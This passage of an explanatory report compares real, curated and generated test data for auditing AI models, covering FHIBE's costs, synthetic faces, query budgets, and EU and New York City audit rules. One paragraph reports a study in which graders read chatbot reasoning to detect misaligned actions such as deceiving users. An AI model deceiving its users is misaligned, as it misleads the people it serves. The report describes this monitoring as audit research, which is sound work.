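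| Journalist | User records, the model's scores and internals, a labelling budget | Many paired inputs to submit to a public service | Evidence of what happens to real users |
| Hospital | Labelled images from a new scanner, machine learning staff, the vendor's model internals | Existing labelled scans, altered to look as if they came from that scanner | Real images from the scanner, and a labelled sample to check the result |
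| Regulator | Recent usage data, specialists | The same test for many companies' models | Legal power to obtain real records |
| Developer | Labels for rare groups, sensitive attributes such as ancestry | Rare combinations, before release | A real sample to correct the results, and outside checks |

Generated cases can be enough for an affected group or a journalist to prove that a model fails in a particular way. If a hiring model repeatedly accepts an application under one name and rejects it under another, that is a failure even though the applicant doesn't exist. The journalist would need the employer's records to find out how many people have lost interviews because of it.

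The developer may gain the most from generated test cases, because it already has the model's internals, the user records and the staff to check the cases. Generation could therefore widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, even though it lets outsiders do more than before. Access to data can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. For example, UNMASK, which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, takes little computing power but needs labelled training data that a journalist is unlikely to have.

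Money alone doesn't give developers good test data. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the leader of Sony's FHIBE project says she asked people at other companies how they tested for bias. They all faced the same shortage of suitable images of people, and none had solved it.

### Where the data burden goes

An auditor using ZOOM doesn't need to collect test images because ZOOM relies on models that other people have already trained on large image collections. Its generator learned from a large set of either human or animal faces, and CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. To audit a skin lesion classifier, the auditor would need a generator trained on images of real skin lesions.

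The scanner experiments in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* show how much data training a generator can require. The paper says the method's value is "not that it removes data requirements altogether". For mammograms, the real labelled test sets held 1,374 images from each of two scanners and 1,860 from a third. The generator used in their place was trained on images from three-quarters of the patients in a collection of over 290,000 images, which included images from those three scanners.

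Training a generator instead of curating a test set can still be worthwhile. A hospital network may already have images on file with the scanner type recorded, whereas a specialist would have to label each image in a new test set. The generator is also trained without diagnoses, so the hospitals could in principle use it to test classifiers for several diseases. But a small clinic with a month-old scanner has neither a labelled test set nor enough images to train a generator. Someone must also draw a diagram of what influences what in the images, and a wrong diagram can produce misleading edits.

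Auditors of chatbots still need conversation records. Williams and colleagues could use OpenAI's own logs for their simulated deployments. Their public substitute was WildChat, whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT and asked for consent to publish the anonymised conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent logs, though still informative. Since WildChat comes from ChatGPT users, it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.

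Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for misaligned actions such as deceiving the user. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the graders, the average error of the WildChat forecasts for these behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An outside auditor can therefore get a rough estimate without the reasoning, at least for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues did not test a public substitute for the records of coding agents.

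The public conversations are free, but an auditor must still pay to run the test. Williams and colleagues generated replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model. Checking every reply with a separate grader for each of 20 behaviours would take two million gradings per model. An auditor could save money by using 10,000 conversations, but would learn little about rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs 16 times in 100,000 replies would appear 1.6 times on average in 10,000, and about one in five such audits would find no case at all.

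### Gradients, scores and answers

An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate gradients and run a search like ZOOM. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it when a model's weights are public.

Many services return only a score, such as a 0.95 probability of "dog". That is enough to measure sensitivity, and the auditor can also estimate gradients by making small changes and seeing how the score changes. With five attributes, each step of a ZOOM-style search would take six queries, one for the current picture and one for each slightly changed attribute. A search of 25 steps would take 150 queries per picture, so an audit of 1,000 pictures would take 150,000 queries.

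Estimating gradients from queries is practical on many services only because the search adjusts five numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 values. If the search adjusted all of them, estimating the gradient for one step on one picture would take about as many queries as the whole five-attribute audit.

Other services return only an answer, which hides any change in the score that is too small to change the answer. Answers alone are enough to count how often an edit changes a decision, so they are enough for the paired hiring audit, Wiles and colleagues' search for misclassified flies and crayfish, and most conversations with an auditing model. If a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor can repeat each question and measure how often each answer occurs. A hundred repetitions give a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either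 way, so measuring small effects takes many more. The company can limit the number of queries or update the model partway through the audit.

### What real people add to a test set

A generated face has no ancestry or pronouns except those in the prompt. If an auditor asks for "a person of African ancestry", the picture reflects what the generator has learned to associate with those words. The audit may then measure how the target model responds to a stereotype. In FHIBE, the people in the photographs reported their own pronouns, ancestry and other attributes, so the auditor doesn't have to guess them from appearance.

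FHIBE also led to findings that generated faces alone could not have established. Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models, which predict whether two pictures show the same person. All three were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more within that group. An auditor could edit pictures to show that changing a hairstyle causes errors, but not to find out whose hairstyles vary more, because the auditor decides how much to vary them.

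In another test, models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they did badly on grey or white facial hair. Face detectors did worse on people with he/him pronouns, and baldness was part of the reason for one detector, RetinaFace. These explanations come from statistical comparisons between different people, so something else that accompanies grey hair could be responsible. An auditor could combine the two kinds of test data, using real photographs to find the gap and a possible cause, then testing that cause with generated images that change only the colour of a beard.

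Consent made FHIBE expensive. Participants could withdraw their images at any time and keep their pay. The median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony rejected 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms. The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was about $74 per image in the final set, excluding the research team's time. GeoDE, a set of photographs without people, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

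But Sony had to pay for this only once. FHIBE is public, so an affected group that could not spend $750,000 can use it to test a face detector, provided it follows the terms of use. The terms forbid trying to identify the people in the pictures or using the data to train race or gender classifiers. A shared curated set can therefore widen access to auditing too, though only for the kinds of model it covers.

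FHIBE is also not a random sample of any population that a model is likely to serve, so a model's error rate on it does not measure how often the model will fail in use. About 45 percent of its images come from Africa and 4 percent from Europe, and it includes no children. Its subjects tend to be closer to the camera and more central than people in web photographs, which probably helps explain why many models did better on it than on older test sets.

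Paying people for photographs also attracted suspected fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because the person who submitted them might not have been the person shown. They then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining subjects and found matches for 14, which suggests that about 3.5 percent of those subjects were still suspect. Removing images to protect consent also made the set less balanced, because it disproportionately affected older people and people with lighter skin. FHIBE also contains some generated content. Sony used a diffusion model to paint over bystanders and number plates, then had people check every image.

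### The privacy case for synthetic faces

An auditor who keeps photographs of real faces takes on legal duties and may later lose the right to use them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois's biometric privacy law, and note that researchers often can't redistribute a dataset after its privacy or consent requirements change. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 image datasets, including seven well-known ones that their creators had withdrawn. A developer without a suitable dataset may not check for bias at all.

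Synthetic faces reduce these problems because the auditor collects nothing from the people a model will judge. The best synthetic sets can already help a buyer choose between face recognition models, because models rank in much the same order on them as on real sets. But generators learn from real faces, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues needed seven real datasets to find out which synthetic ones worked. If a few researchers do such checks under strict safeguards, though, many other auditors can use the results without storing any real faces.

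Privacy protection also doesn't guarantee open access. SynMulti-PIE, one of the sets that produced poor model rankings, came with its developers' argument that the pictures don't reveal the real people in the generator's training data, but they evaluated only 64 identities. MorphFace, one of the two best sets, was available only on request from its developers. A journalist might find it harder to get than FHIBE, which can be downloaded.

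### Two laws with opposite preferences

European Union law limits the use of sensitive personal information by requiring developers to consider synthetic data first when they look for bias. New York City's rules for hiring tools are meant to show how a tool treats applicants, so they start with real data and allow other test data as a fallback.

Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot be used effectively for this, and they must record why. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the Act's Article 10(5) with this broader provision. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

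The old paragraph covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, but it does not oblige this wider group to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same reform moved the deadlines for many high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, but developers can already rely on Article 4a while they prepare.

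Even the two best synthetic face sets were a poor guide to how often a strict system wrongly rejects people. A developer who needs that rate for people of one ancestry might cite this result to justify using real data.

Developers cannot use Article 4a to build another public dataset like FHIBE, because they must not let other parties access the sensitive data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. FHIBE can remain public because its subjects consented to publication. Journalists and affected groups cannot rely on Article 4a unless they develop or use the system themselves.

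The provision sets out when a developer may use sensitive data. It doesn't say that a good result on synthetic data proves a system fair. Article 10 separately requires the data used to test high-risk systems to meet quality criteria, and trying synthetic data first doesn't by itself satisfy them.

In New York City, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool. Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm explain in *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* (2023) that an auditor may use "test data" when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, but they note that the rules give few details about what test data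 must look like.

An employer may lack usable historical data even after thousands of applications. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* reports that employers may not guess applicants' demographic details or use software to infer them. If too few applicants have stated their race, the employer can use test data or other employers' historical data. Littler's *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance* says that the city leaves much of this choice to the independent auditor, and that employers should seek the auditor's advice on whether to use synthetic data.

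Test data that the rules permit can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with career gaps, which are more common among the women who apply. It shortlists 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women, so the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. An auditor who generates 1,000 applications and changes only the name and pronouns in each will find equal rates, because both versions have the same career history. If the auditor instead generates separate applications for men and women, the ratio will depend on how many career gaps the generator gives each group. The auditor needs real applicants' records to find the 70 percent ratio.
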